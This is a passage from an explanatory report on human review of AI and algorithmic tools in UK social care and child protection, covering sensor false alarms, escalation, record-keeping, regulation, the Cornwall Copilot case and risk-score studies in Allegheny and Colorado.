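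A precision of 45.3% looks far better than 2%, mainly because these residents fell so often, about once every three and a half days of monitoring. The cameras raised 47 false alarms, or one every five or six days in each room. At that rate, a 40-bed home would get about seven false alarms a day. If its residents each fell 1.7 times a year, only about 1% of its alerts would be real. A provider should ask a supplier for the number of false alarms per resident per day, then use that and its own number of falls to work out the precision.

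Studies also differ in what they count as a true alarm. In *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device*, 68% of 119 hospital alarms were true, meaning that a patient was leaving the bed. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* reports 4,409 alarms from 216 people in the Czech Republic who used telecare, in which a person at home wears an alarm linked to a monitoring centre. The centre had to intervene in 16.6% of cases, and 55.3% were accidental. Most of the accidental alarms were button presses, so better fall detection would have made little difference.

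None of these percentages measures how often staff override alerts. To measure how often staff wrongly dismiss an alert, a provider has to know which alerts they silenced without going to the room and what had happened there. A phone log records only the first tap, so it doesn't show whether the worker went.

### What reduces false alarms

Better sensors can help. In *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium*, a controlled hospital trial, a radar monitor gave fewer bed-exit warnings a day than a contact mat, and nurses spent less time in the room with the radar. Patients fell three to four times as often with the mat, though there were only 27 bed-exit falls. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found reports that built-in bed alarms, with settings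 adjusted for each patient, caused less alarm fatigue than separate pressure pads. No randomised trial had tested whether they were better.

Another approach is to send each alert to fewer people. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* (Nahid, Ahad and Inoue, 2025) reports a seven-day test of such a system with 28 residents and four nurses. The system cut the nurses' average alarm load to 27.5% of what it would have been if every alert had gone to all of them. Sending each alert to only one nurse would by itself cut the load to 25%, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The system also discards alerts when a nurse is too far away to respond in time. Under that rule, if every nurse is too far away, nobody is told that a resident is trying to stand. An alert that the nearest worker can't answer should go to someone else.

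Some care homes have stopped using bed and chair alarms. Stephen and colleagues trace published accounts of this back to 2011, with up to 75% of residents on alarms before the change. The homes thought staff had come to wait for the alarm instead of learning what each resident needed. Hospital research supports the change: *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* cites meta-analyses and a later randomised trial which found that high use of alarms doesn't reduce falls. The Department of Health and Social Care's page links to a case study that reports an 84% cut in falls with a sensor lamp, but it comes from a single care home.

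Those trials tested alarms meant to prevent falls by warning that someone is getting up. A fall detector sounds after the person has fallen, so its main benefit is that help comes sooner. A provider should therefore judge it by how long residents lie on the floor before help arrives.

### Where escalation routes fail

The Innovation Agency, an NHS innovation network in north-west England, trains care homes using the case of a nursing home resident who died of sepsis. Staff sought help at night, and the out-of-hours doctor told them to wait until morning for antibiotics. They rang the doctor again at 3.30 because the resident's blood pressure and oxygen were falling, then called 999 at 4.00. The resident died at 9.30. Nobody had worked out the resident's NEWS score, which the trainers calculate would have been 7. They chose the case to promote the score, and it can't show that a 7 would have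 changed the doctor's advice, but it does show that the staff had no route for escalating past a doctor who told them to wait.

A home can find some of these gaps before they matter. It should list who takes escalated cases at every hour of the week, with a backup for each person, and somebody should ring both numbers at three in the morning to check who answers. The instructions should also tell staff when to stop waiting and call 999 for each type of case.

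Escalation can create queues that are hard to see. If ten care workers each pass four concerns to the same nurse during a 12-hour shift, and each concern takes her 15 minutes, she has ten hours of work before she gives out any medicines. Every unnecessary escalation makes the next person wait longer, so the burden counted in the hand-over rule rises as more people use the route. If a provider sets its software to escalate anything below 90% confidence, those automatic escalations alone could fill the nurse's shift.

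Escalating everything is understandable, because a care worker takes a personal risk by keeping a decision and very little by passing it on. One senior carer told Moore and colleagues that once staff had reported a concern, "we're covered". A nursing home manager complained that if "somebody clears their throat, they're running down to the clinic". The manager of another home thought seniors could handle 90% of what care workers brought them. If seniors had clear authority to close the simpler cases, many of those cases would no longer go to the nurse. Replying to care workers also helps, because one who hears why a cough was harmless can use that the next time.

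Other staff wait too long. In Moore's interviews, homes watched for between a few hours and three days before seeking advice about a resident who wasn't improving. Several people felt they had to be "forceful" with GPs, which is hard for a new care worker or one who has already had a curt reply from the same surgery. A score can make the call easier. A senior carer valued being able to say "Their NEWS is at 6", because it showed the doctor that she knew what she was talking about. A written trigger can also help, because the care worker can explain that the home requires the call.

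### The call about Mrs Hale

At 4.45 on Friday, the senior carer takes Mrs Hale's observations. Her blood pressure lying down is 138 over 80, and her NEWS2 score is 0. Mrs Hale then stands up, with a second care worker beside her, and feels dizzy. After a minute, the upper figure has dropped to 108. A fall of 20 or more on standing is usually considered a concern. NEWS2 doesn't count this change, so if the home escalated only high scores, staff wouldn't ring anyone about it.

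The senior carer rings the GP practice at 4.55 with her notes under the SBARD headings.

| Heading | What she has written |
|---|---|
| Situation | "Mrs Hale, 84, has fallen twice this week. She is dizzy when she stands." |
| Background | "She started a blood pressure tablet last Friday evening. The first fall was on Monday." |
| Assessment | "138 lying, 108 standing. No injury that we can find. I think it could be the tablet." |
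| Recommendation | "I need to know before six whether to give tonight's dose." |
| Decision | Empty until someone answers |

The receptionist offers a call-back by half past six. The senior carer says this would be after the dose is due, and asks whether the practice pharmacist could ring sooner. The pharmacist rings at 5.25, goes through the readings and speaks to the GP. The GP decides to stop the tablet until Monday's visit. The pharmacist asks staff to repeat the lying and standing readings each morning, to ring NHS 111 if the dizziness gets worse, and to call 999 if Mrs Hale collapses.

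The senior carer fills in the last row and tells the night staff about the tablet and the readings. She then edits the software's suggestion so that, until the GP has seen Mrs Hale, one person will still walk with her and one will stand beside her whenever she gets up. She also messages the care worker who wrote "came over dizzy" on Monday to explain what happened as a result. If the home had required staff to ring the practice about any fall within two weeks of a new medicine, someone would have rung on Monday, three days before the second fall.

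## Who answers for the decision, and what must be recorded

If Mrs Hale falls again that night, her family may ask why one person was walking with her when the software had proposed two. The senior carer who edited the proposal, the GP who stopped the tablet, the registered manager who decided how staff would use the software, and the supplier that built it all answer to different people.

In England, the senior carer answers mainly to her employer. The provider answers to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which can prosecute it for unsafe care that causes avoidable harm. A family seeking compensation would usually claim against the provider, because English law generally makes employers liable for their staff's negligence at work. A social worker also answers to a professional regulator. The supplier's share of responsibility depends largely on its contract. All of them need a record of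 the decision to explain it properly months later.

### What to keep for each decision

Regulation 17, which CQC enforces, requires providers to keep an accurate and complete record of each person's care, made at the time, including decisions about that care. This covers the senior carer's decision, but the regulation predates AI care planning and does not mention the software's draft. To reconstruct what happened, a provider also needs to keep the draft.

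| What to keep | In Mrs Hale's case | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI used, and what it could not see | Both fall entries; the tablet entry, read but not used; no access to the medicines record | Working out whether an error began in the notes or in the software |
| The suggestion, word for word | "When Mrs Hale walks: one person → two people" | Comparing it with the final plan |
| The version | The software release, the AI model and the home's own settings on 11 September | Finding other suggestions with the same fault |
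| What the screen showed | The tablet entry in the second row; "Not checked: medicines record" | Judging what the reviewer could have known |
| Who decided what, and when | Senior carer: "cannot tell" at 4.45, edited at 5.40 | Knowing whom to ask, and which shifts worked from which plan |
| Why | "She falls getting up, not walking" | Letting the next shift, or an investigator, follow the reasoning |
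| Any escalation | Call to the GP practice at 4.55; pharmacist's reply at 5.25; GP stops the tablet until Monday | Showing who took over which decision, and on what information |
| Working conditions | Nine other suggestions waiting; full staffing | Judging whether the reviewer had a fair chance to check |

The provider should save each suggestion because the software may not produce the same one again. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and suppliers update their models. The provider should also save the version of the notes that the software used, because staff may correct them later.

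The software can collect most of this automatically. The senior carer has to type only her reasons and the results of her calls, which belong in the care notes anyway.

Deciding whether to keep recordings of conversations is harder. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026), an article from a charity that explains family court cases, summarises research by the law reform charity JUSTICE on councils' transcription tools. Because the audio is not available later, a social worker giving evidence after several months may struggle to recognise the AI's account of a meeting, especially if she never checked it at the time. The tools also tend to fill in gaps. But keeping every recording for years would intrude on people's privacy, and data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. One compromise would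 be to delete the audio only after the social worker has checked the note and the person has had a chance to correct it.

### A log proves a click

The log entry for a changed care plan might read "Accepted, senior carer, 16.41". The entry would be the same whether the carer read the source entries and went to see the resident before accepting the change, or tapped the button on her way to answer a call bell.

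More detailed logs help only a little. They can sometimes show that no proper check took place, as when someone accepts an eight-page plan four seconds after opening it, but they can rarely show that one did. A record that the plan was open for three minutes doesn't show whether the reviewer spent that time reading it or helping someone to the toilet.

A tick box that reads "I have checked this against the notes" makes it clearer who has taken responsibility, but a reviewer can tick it without checking. Better evidence would be something the reviewer could have learned only by checking, such as Mrs Hale's blood pressure when she stood up. Even that would show only that the senior carer had looked into the dizziness. She could still have missed an error elsewhere in the plan.

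### What UK regulators and governments require

Official documents across the UK agree that people remain responsible for decisions made with AI. They give much less detail about what a reviewer has to do.

CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, last updated on 21 May 2026, sets out principles that providers must follow to comply with existing regulations. Under one of those regulations, Regulation 12 on safe care, CQC treats AI as equipment that has to be safe. AI may "enhance, but not replace human decision making", and there must be "clear mechanisms for addressing issues or harm caused by AI". Under the heading "Human oversight", CQC expects that "AI outputs and processes are continuously monitored and evaluated". A manager could arguably meet that wording by sampling the software's output, without anyone checking each suggestion before it takes effect.

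CQC does not specify who should review a suggestion, how they should do it or what they should record. It concedes that accountability and liability "can be unclear" when something goes wrong. It is considering how providers' use of AI should affect its own assessments, and may write guidance for particular kinds of service.

The Department of Health and Social Care requires care staff to review any AI-assisted care plan "to make sure it's accurate", but the rule leaves open which member of staff should do this and what they should compare the plan with. An agency worker who knew nothing about the resident could read the plan, notice nothing odd and claim to have complied.

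The joint guidance of 20 November is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties. The Department for Education describes it as a foundation for later resources and published a quick guide for practitioners alongside it. The Department of Health and Social Care's press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), lists "governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight" among the guidance's principles. In the same release, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, says that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use."

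Scotland has interim guidance while the government prepares a full framework. McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) set it out in *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a letter to NHS and council leaders dated 17 August. They ask for "appropriate human oversight" of decisions affecting people and services, but do not define "appropriate". They encourage every organisation to give a specific group responsibility for overseeing AI, and advise organisations to examine who would be liable under their supplier contracts. In *Principles for using AI*, written for people who run public services, the Scottish Government asks for "meaningful human review" where AI could affect individuals.

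The Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC) regulates Scotland's care workforce. In its *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), adapted from a Welsh guide, it tells staff that "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." Care workers in Scotland generally have to register with the council, so carelessly accepting an AI suggestion could in principle put their registration at risk. Most care workers in England have no such registration.

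Providers and councils have noticed how general these rules are. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reports a charity's call for more help with using AI safely. Lacey found that people in councils widely supported having a human in the loop, but asked what meaningful review, challenge and accountability look like in a busy service. They also asked how much auditing AI output needs and wanted practical guidance on checking it. Lacey's briefing draws on four discussions with suppliers, two with sector bodies and one meeting in August 2026, so it can't show how many councils share these questions. The November guidance, published three months later, may have answered some of them.

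### When the law treats a check as no check

Human review affects whether a decision falls under the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote those rules, and under the new Article 22A a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules apply to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. A council's refusal to provide support would probably count, but a draft note about someone's lunch would not.

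Suppose a council's software recommends closing 60 requests for help, and a member of staff approves all of them in ten minutes. If her involvement was not meaningful, the council has made 60 solely automated decisions, however it describes them in its policy. Requests for care usually contain health information, and Article 22B allows solely automated decisions based on it only under narrow conditions, such as the person's explicit consent. Even where the decisions are lawful, Article 22C requires the council to tell the people affected about them and let those people put their case, ask for a person to intervene and contest the result.

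The Act does not fully define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and lets ministers make further rules. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, gives a more practical test in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*. Reviewers should take an active part, consider all the information that went into the recommendation and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to disagree. If they routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

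That guidance predates the Act, and McLaughlin and colleagues warn that it is under review and may change. It is still more specific about the reviewer's task than the care regulators' documents. It also makes the weakness of click logs a legal problem, because a council with only a list of approvals would struggle to show that anyone had made a genuine assessment.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

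Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is weak protection. Medical students in Lyell's experiment followed wrong alerts despite a warning.

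Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many complaints and court cases about care.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments made in July moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to a list of uses that includes public authorities' assessments of who is eligible for essential services. A tool that scored whether someone in an EU country qualified for publicly funded care would probably be on that list. The later date applies to AI in products that already need independent safety checks under EU law, including some medical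 devices, so it could cover certain pain assessment tools. Software that only drafts visit notes for a private care home would usually fall into neither group.

Few care homes in England will have to comply with the Act. It covers UK companies that sell AI systems in the EU, or whose systems produce output for use there. McLaughlin and colleagues describe it as covering UK companies whose systems affect "EU markets or citizens", but "citizens" makes the Act sound too broad. Having a Polish resident does not bring a care home in Leeds under the Act. English homes may still benefit if a supplier builds better review screens for its EU customers and sells everyone the same product.

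### Cornwall Council v M and F

In September 2026, the family court in Truro heard a case in which a professional had taken responsibility for AI-written text without checking it properly. Cornwall Council had applied for care orders for three children after the court found that their parents had seriously abused two of them and an older sibling. An independent social worker, as an expert witness, had submitted five assessments of whether the parents or other relatives could look after the children.

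She did not mention AI in her first report. She later explained that Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot had helped her organise and draft it, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's article *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026). She said she had verified all the report's content and took full professional responsibility for it.

Two of her later reports contained Copilot's comments on its drafting, including one that described the new version as "more likely to withstand cross-examination". In court, she said that AI had generated one entire report from her notes, but that the opinions were hers.

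The Transparency Project reports that the judge, HHJ Flexman, saw "no significant issue" with using Copilot for transcription, spelling and grammar. Generating a whole report was riskier. AI had produced the analysis, structure and layout, and the writing sounded very different from the expert's evidence in person. The judge accepted that the source material was the expert's own and that help with presentation can be hard to separate from AI authorship. But the leftover comments showed that the expert had not overseen the reports adequately. The court gave her evidence little weight, partly for this reason and partly because her written and oral evidence lacked rigour and clarity.

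The reports had other faults, but it was unclear whether they came from the AI or the expert's notes. A record with the notes, Copilot's draft and her edits side by side might have shown which.

A single case can't show how often reviewers fail, and Copilot's comments were unusually easy to spot. A made-up remark attributed to one of the children would not have stood out in the same way. The Academy of Experts, whose guidance the judge considered, treats generating the substance of a report as a high-risk use of AI and summarising information as a low-risk one. That distinction is doubtful in social work, as is techUK's description of summaries as low-risk.

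Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also describes an earlier case, *Abbott v MOD*, in which the High Court gave no weight to evidence based on an AI tool because nobody could find out how it had produced its results. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has since recommended that experts declare any use of AI that generates or influences the substance of a report. The court would then know when to ask questions, but it wouldn't know from the declaration alone whether the expert had checked anything.

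### Does a duty to review shift the blame?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. Some of the policies restricted decisions made without a person, some stressed that officials could disagree with the software, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice and have trouble telling one from the other.

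Green also argues that these policies make it easier to adopt flawed tools, because the agency can answer any objection by promising that a person will check the output. If the tool then causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who approved its output, although she did not choose the tool, design the screen or set her own workload. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

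Green would require an agency to justify using any algorithm at all for a decision, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before using one. The public would then have a say in whether to approve the algorithm's use.

English councils show signs of the same problem. Eichler (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils and found that they differed widely on who was responsible for oversight. Its researchers warned that social workers could bear a disproportionate share of the risk from errors in AI-written text. Councils have a strong reason to adopt the tools. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that a pilot in Swindon cut the time to write up an assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. The department does not report how much of the remaining time staff spent checking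 the text, or how many errors they missed.

An experiment with carers supports Green's view that people find the promise of a human check reassuring. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) examined how such a check affects people's sense of fairness. They recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed answers from 1,102, of whom 8.6% worked in social care. Each carer read about Alex, who needs help because of mobility problems and has an hour-long assessment with a social worker. They read one of three randomly assigned versions, in which the social worker typed her own notes, used an AI summary after checking and correcting it, or used an AI summary without checking it.

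The carers then rated the process on nine measures of fairness. For four of these, the table shows the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about the process | Social worker's own notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| It provided enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| It was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
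| It treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| It respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |

A human check made AI notes much more acceptable to the carers, but they still rated the checked summary lower than the social worker's own notes on three of the nine measures: privacy, treating Alex as a person, and collecting no more information than necessary. On the other six, average ratings did not differ significantly.

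The experiment did not test whether checking works. The carers read that the social worker had made corrections "where necessary", so they had good reason to assume the summary was now accurate. The wording of the unchecked scenario also drew attention to the missing check, which may have lowered that scenario's ratings. Meers and colleagues don't claim that their sample represents the public. But if people react the same way to a real council's promise of human review, they could trust a poor check as much as a good one.

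In written comments, some carers wanted the person being assessed to also see the summary and correct it. This idea deserves more attention than the official documents give it. Alex was in the room, and may notice at once that the summary gives the wrong reason for a missed hospital appointment. This check would not work for everyone, since some people cannot read or remember well enough to do it, and others may be reluctant to contradict a social worker they depend on.

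### The case for a named person

Many regulators and professionals still want a named person to answer for each decision. The SSSC takes this position, and Lacey's contributors agreed that accountability must stay with the professional. Their view can be defended against Green's, although they were not replying to him.

Accountability is meant to catch errors, and also to give the person receiving care someone to question, who can explain the decision, correct it and face consequences for carelessness, none of which software can do. In the Cornwall case, the court could question the social worker, find out how she had written her reports and discount them. The family would have nobody to cross-examine if an assessment had no human author.

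Accountability may also make people check more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. However, the students had the information they needed to catch the aid's mistakes. A care worker who can't open the medicines record can't check an AI suggestion against it, even if she is accountable for the decision.

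Green's evidence is a good reason not to treat the reviewer as the main safeguard, but it doesn't imply that nobody should answer for the decision. Lacey's contributors similarly wanted professionals to remain accountable, but also wanted organisations to build time for review, challenge and sign-off into the work. A fair system would hold each person responsible for what they could see and change.

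Suppose Mrs Hale's senior carer had accepted the proposal at 16.41, and Mrs Hale had fallen a third time as she got out of bed that night. If the screen had shown the tablet entry and the carer had had time to read it, she should answer for ignoring it. If the carer had 60 suggestions to review and two colleagues off sick, most of the responsibility should lie with the provider. If a software update had switched off the rule that displays new medicines after a fall, the supplier should answer for that, along with anyone at the home who had agreed to test updates and didn't. In each case the log would read "Accepted, senior carer, 16.41", so an investigator would need the saved screen, the workload and the software version to tell the three cases apart.

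## Do staff catch wrong risk scores? Evidence from child protection

Researchers can only tell whether reviewers catch wrong suggestions if they know which suggestions were wrong, and in a working service usually nobody knows. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania is a rare exception. A software fault gave its child protection staff some wrong risk scores in 2016 and 2017, and researchers could later compare them with the scores that staff should have seen. The evidence predates today's language models and concerns a statistical risk score, but it comes from real decisions by trained staff.

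### From phone call to decision

The county, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe four steps:

1. Somebody reports a concern about a child to the hotline, and a call worker gathers information about the family.
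2. She assesses the risk and recommends whether the county should investigate.
3. She then runs the tool, which displays a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest).
4. Her supervisor reads the report and the score, and makes the final decision.

For each child, the first version of the tool predicted the chance of going into foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the chance of a new report within two years if it didn't. It used county records, including those on earlier child protection cases, welfare payments, crime and mental health. Staff saw only the family's highest score across all children and both predictions, with no explanation.

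If any child scored 18 or more for foster care, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, but staff could still close the report with a supervisor's approval.

### When a fault changed the scores

The tool's live database searches sometimes returned zero instead of the real figure, so a family with three earlier reports could count as having none. Most of the resulting score errors were small, but some added or removed a mandatory flag.

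De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) compared the score shown on screen with the score the tool should have produced. They excluded reports with no score, those the law required the county to investigate, and those about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

Staff clearly took the tool into account to some extent. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but it chose different ones. Among reports that would have received a mandatory flag if the score had been calculated correctly, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

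| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| A mandatory flag, right or wrong | 66% |
| A mandatory flag that should not have been there | 57% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was right or too high | Around 30% |

Staff overrode 43% of the wrong flags and 34% of all flags, so they must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones. They were more likely to override a flag when it was wrong, but they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families.

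Staff did better with scores that were too low. They investigated families that should have been flagged about as often whatever score they saw, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high made a clear difference only in the top band. One possible reason is that a worker who looks up a family can find history that a low score doesn't reflect, but will find nothing in the file to show that a high score is wrong.

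The same researchers later repeated the work with regression analysis, which adjusts for other differences between cases (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). They again found that staff avoided many mistakes when the score was too low, but also found a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases where closing the report needed a supervisor's approval.

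### What "appropriate" means when nobody knows the risk

De-Arteaga and colleagues call it appropriate when staff override a miscalculated score. A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the tool should have displayed, whether or not it was right about the child.

Even when the score is correct, a family scored 6 may need a visit that day if the caller has described something alarming, and a family scored 19 may not need one if a social worker was there last week. An override can therefore count as appropriate under this definition and still leave a child in danger.

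For the same reason, 43% is a poor estimate of how often staff caught wrong flags. Staff also closed many reports with correct flags, sometimes for good reasons, so they would have closed some of the wrongly flagged reports without suspecting a fault. A call worker who judged the family on its history would often have reached the right decision without noticing that the score was wrong.

The study includes one check that doesn't depend on the score. After an investigation, a social worker who has visited the family decides whether to offer services. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low received services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests staff were right to investigate the families whose score was too low, but the check doesn't cover families nobody visited.

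### Race and worker discretion

Cheng and colleagues reported that if the tool had made the decisions alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. When workers made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points. The published paper still contains these figures, but the county later supplied corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the revised results.

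| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone: every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone: mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The last row is derived from the paper's count of flagged children and is not one of its scenarios. It matters because the gap depends partly on the cut-off. Investigating every score of 15 or more would have covered 58% of children, well above the workers' rate. If a rule had selected as many families for investigation as the workers did, the gap would probably have been between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still wider than the workers' gap.

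The workers reduced the racial gap in investigations only in comparison with a policy that the county never adopted. The gap changed very little from their own decisions before the tool, and Fogliato and colleagues likewise found no effect on racial disparities. The comparison is still useful because it shows that workers did not pass on the tool's larger disparity. A gap in investigations does not measure error, since rates of need may differ, and an investigation can bring a family help as well as distress.

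The new data also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it. In the first analysis, the tool was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. They add that both analyses judge workers on how well they predict the outcomes the tool was built to predict, which is not what workers are trying to do.

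### How workers judged the score

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed staff who use a risk-scoring tool. How far staff relied on the score depended on what they knew about the case beyond the tool's data, what they thought the tool was good at, and how much pressure they felt from their organisation to use it. They also knew that its predictions didn't match what they had to decide, because the tool predicts outcomes up to two years ahead and call workers want to know whether a child is safe now.

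GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog summary of Cheng's research, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. A prison term from ten years ago, she said, "has nothing to do with what's going on today". One case isn't enough to tell whether she was correcting the tool, which counts criminal history towards the score, or dismissing something that does predict harm.

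Hotline staff also have little chance to find out how their decisions turned out. If a call worker closes a report and nobody calls about the family again, she doesn't learn whether the children were safe.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the call workers had learned to read the original records before any score existed, and wondered whether people hired later would be as good at spotting the tool's mistakes. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the risk scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. This suggests that the independence seen in Allegheny could fade as longer-serving staff leave. However, the study doesn't show that newer staff made more errors, and following a good score closely isn't a mistake.

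Case notes often contain information that a risk score lacks. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, compared caseworkers' notes with the ratings the caseworkers had entered on a standard risk form in Washington State. The form recorded no risk in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 9.5% of cases where they described medical evidence of physical injury. Some of these differences may have had good explanations, such as a danger that had passed by the time the caseworker wrote the notes. But software trained only on the form would lack the information in the notes.

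### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies examine past decisions, so they can't show whether the tool made children better off. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, tested this in a large Colorado county with a similar tool by the same developers. The latest version of their paper, from February 2026, corrects some earlier results.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. The researchers randomly assigned each household to have its score available or hidden, and the household kept that status if anyone reported it again. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning, read out the report, looked up the family's history and agreed on what to do. If a score was available, the team did not have to use it, but somebody usually looked it up, and the notes recorded it in 73% of cases.

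The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. If one child later went into care and another didn't, the tool would rank the first as riskier about 76% of the time. The tool used nothing from the new report, so staff always had information it lacked, and their training stressed this.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the tool nor the teams could see. They combined six kinds of visit, including injuries, emergencies and drug exposure, into one index. Children whose scores were available did better on the index by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average difference (*p* = 0.046; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 22). Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, though this result was slightly less certain (*p* = 0.068). The share of children in the worst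 1% of the index fell by 60%. Grimon and Mills had not planned this last comparison, or the exact way they combined the six measures, in advance.

Seeing the score changed which families the teams investigated, but not because they followed it. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see it. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score had been available, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat less harm afterwards when the score had been available.

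Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by summarising the family's history, so teams could think about what had changed. When a score was available, the discussion notes more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new or old. The benefit was almost entirely in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

The results on race are much weaker. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk scores than other children at the same level of risk. With the score, the gap almost disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. An earlier version of the paper also reported strong evidence that the tool narrowed differences in harm between richer and poorer children and between ethnic groups. Grimon and Mills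 have since traced that result to a problem with a statistical command, and the corrected differences could be due to chance.

The tool's developers led the research programme that included the trial, though the hospital data were independent of them. The trial took place in one county during the pandemic. It found no clear effect on new reports or foster care placements, and it did not test what happens when a score is wrong.

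### Correcting the tool or ignoring it

Staff in Allegheny may have corrected the tool because they had information it lacked: the caller's account and the original records, which still showed the right history when the tool had counted it as zero. This was about the easiest kind of fault for a person to compensate for. If the records themselves had been wrong, the mistake would have affected both the tool's score and the staff's judgement.

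A less flattering explanation is that staff mostly kept deciding as they had before, so neither right nor wrong scores made much difference. The investigation rate for families who should have had a flag hardly depended on the score displayed, as one would expect if staff ignored it. But the rise from 58% to 71% doesn't fit with staff ignoring the score completely. Most likely, they treated it as one more piece of information, and it seldom settled the decision.

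Staff can also do harm by disregarding some of the flags. If the 71% figure is a fair guide, more than a quarter of correctly flagged families were not investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't report how many children in those families were later hurt.

The Colorado trial has better evidence on this point. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden and about 0.1 above when it was available. The estimate is imprecise (*p* = 0.07), but it suggests that teams who saw a high score and still decided not to investigate were mostly right, and that teams without the score were missing some children who were in real danger.

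Grimon and Mills also estimated how the tool would have done by itself, which the law didn't allow them to test directly. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, it did no better than people who were free to disagree with it, though the difference was too small to be sure which would have done better.

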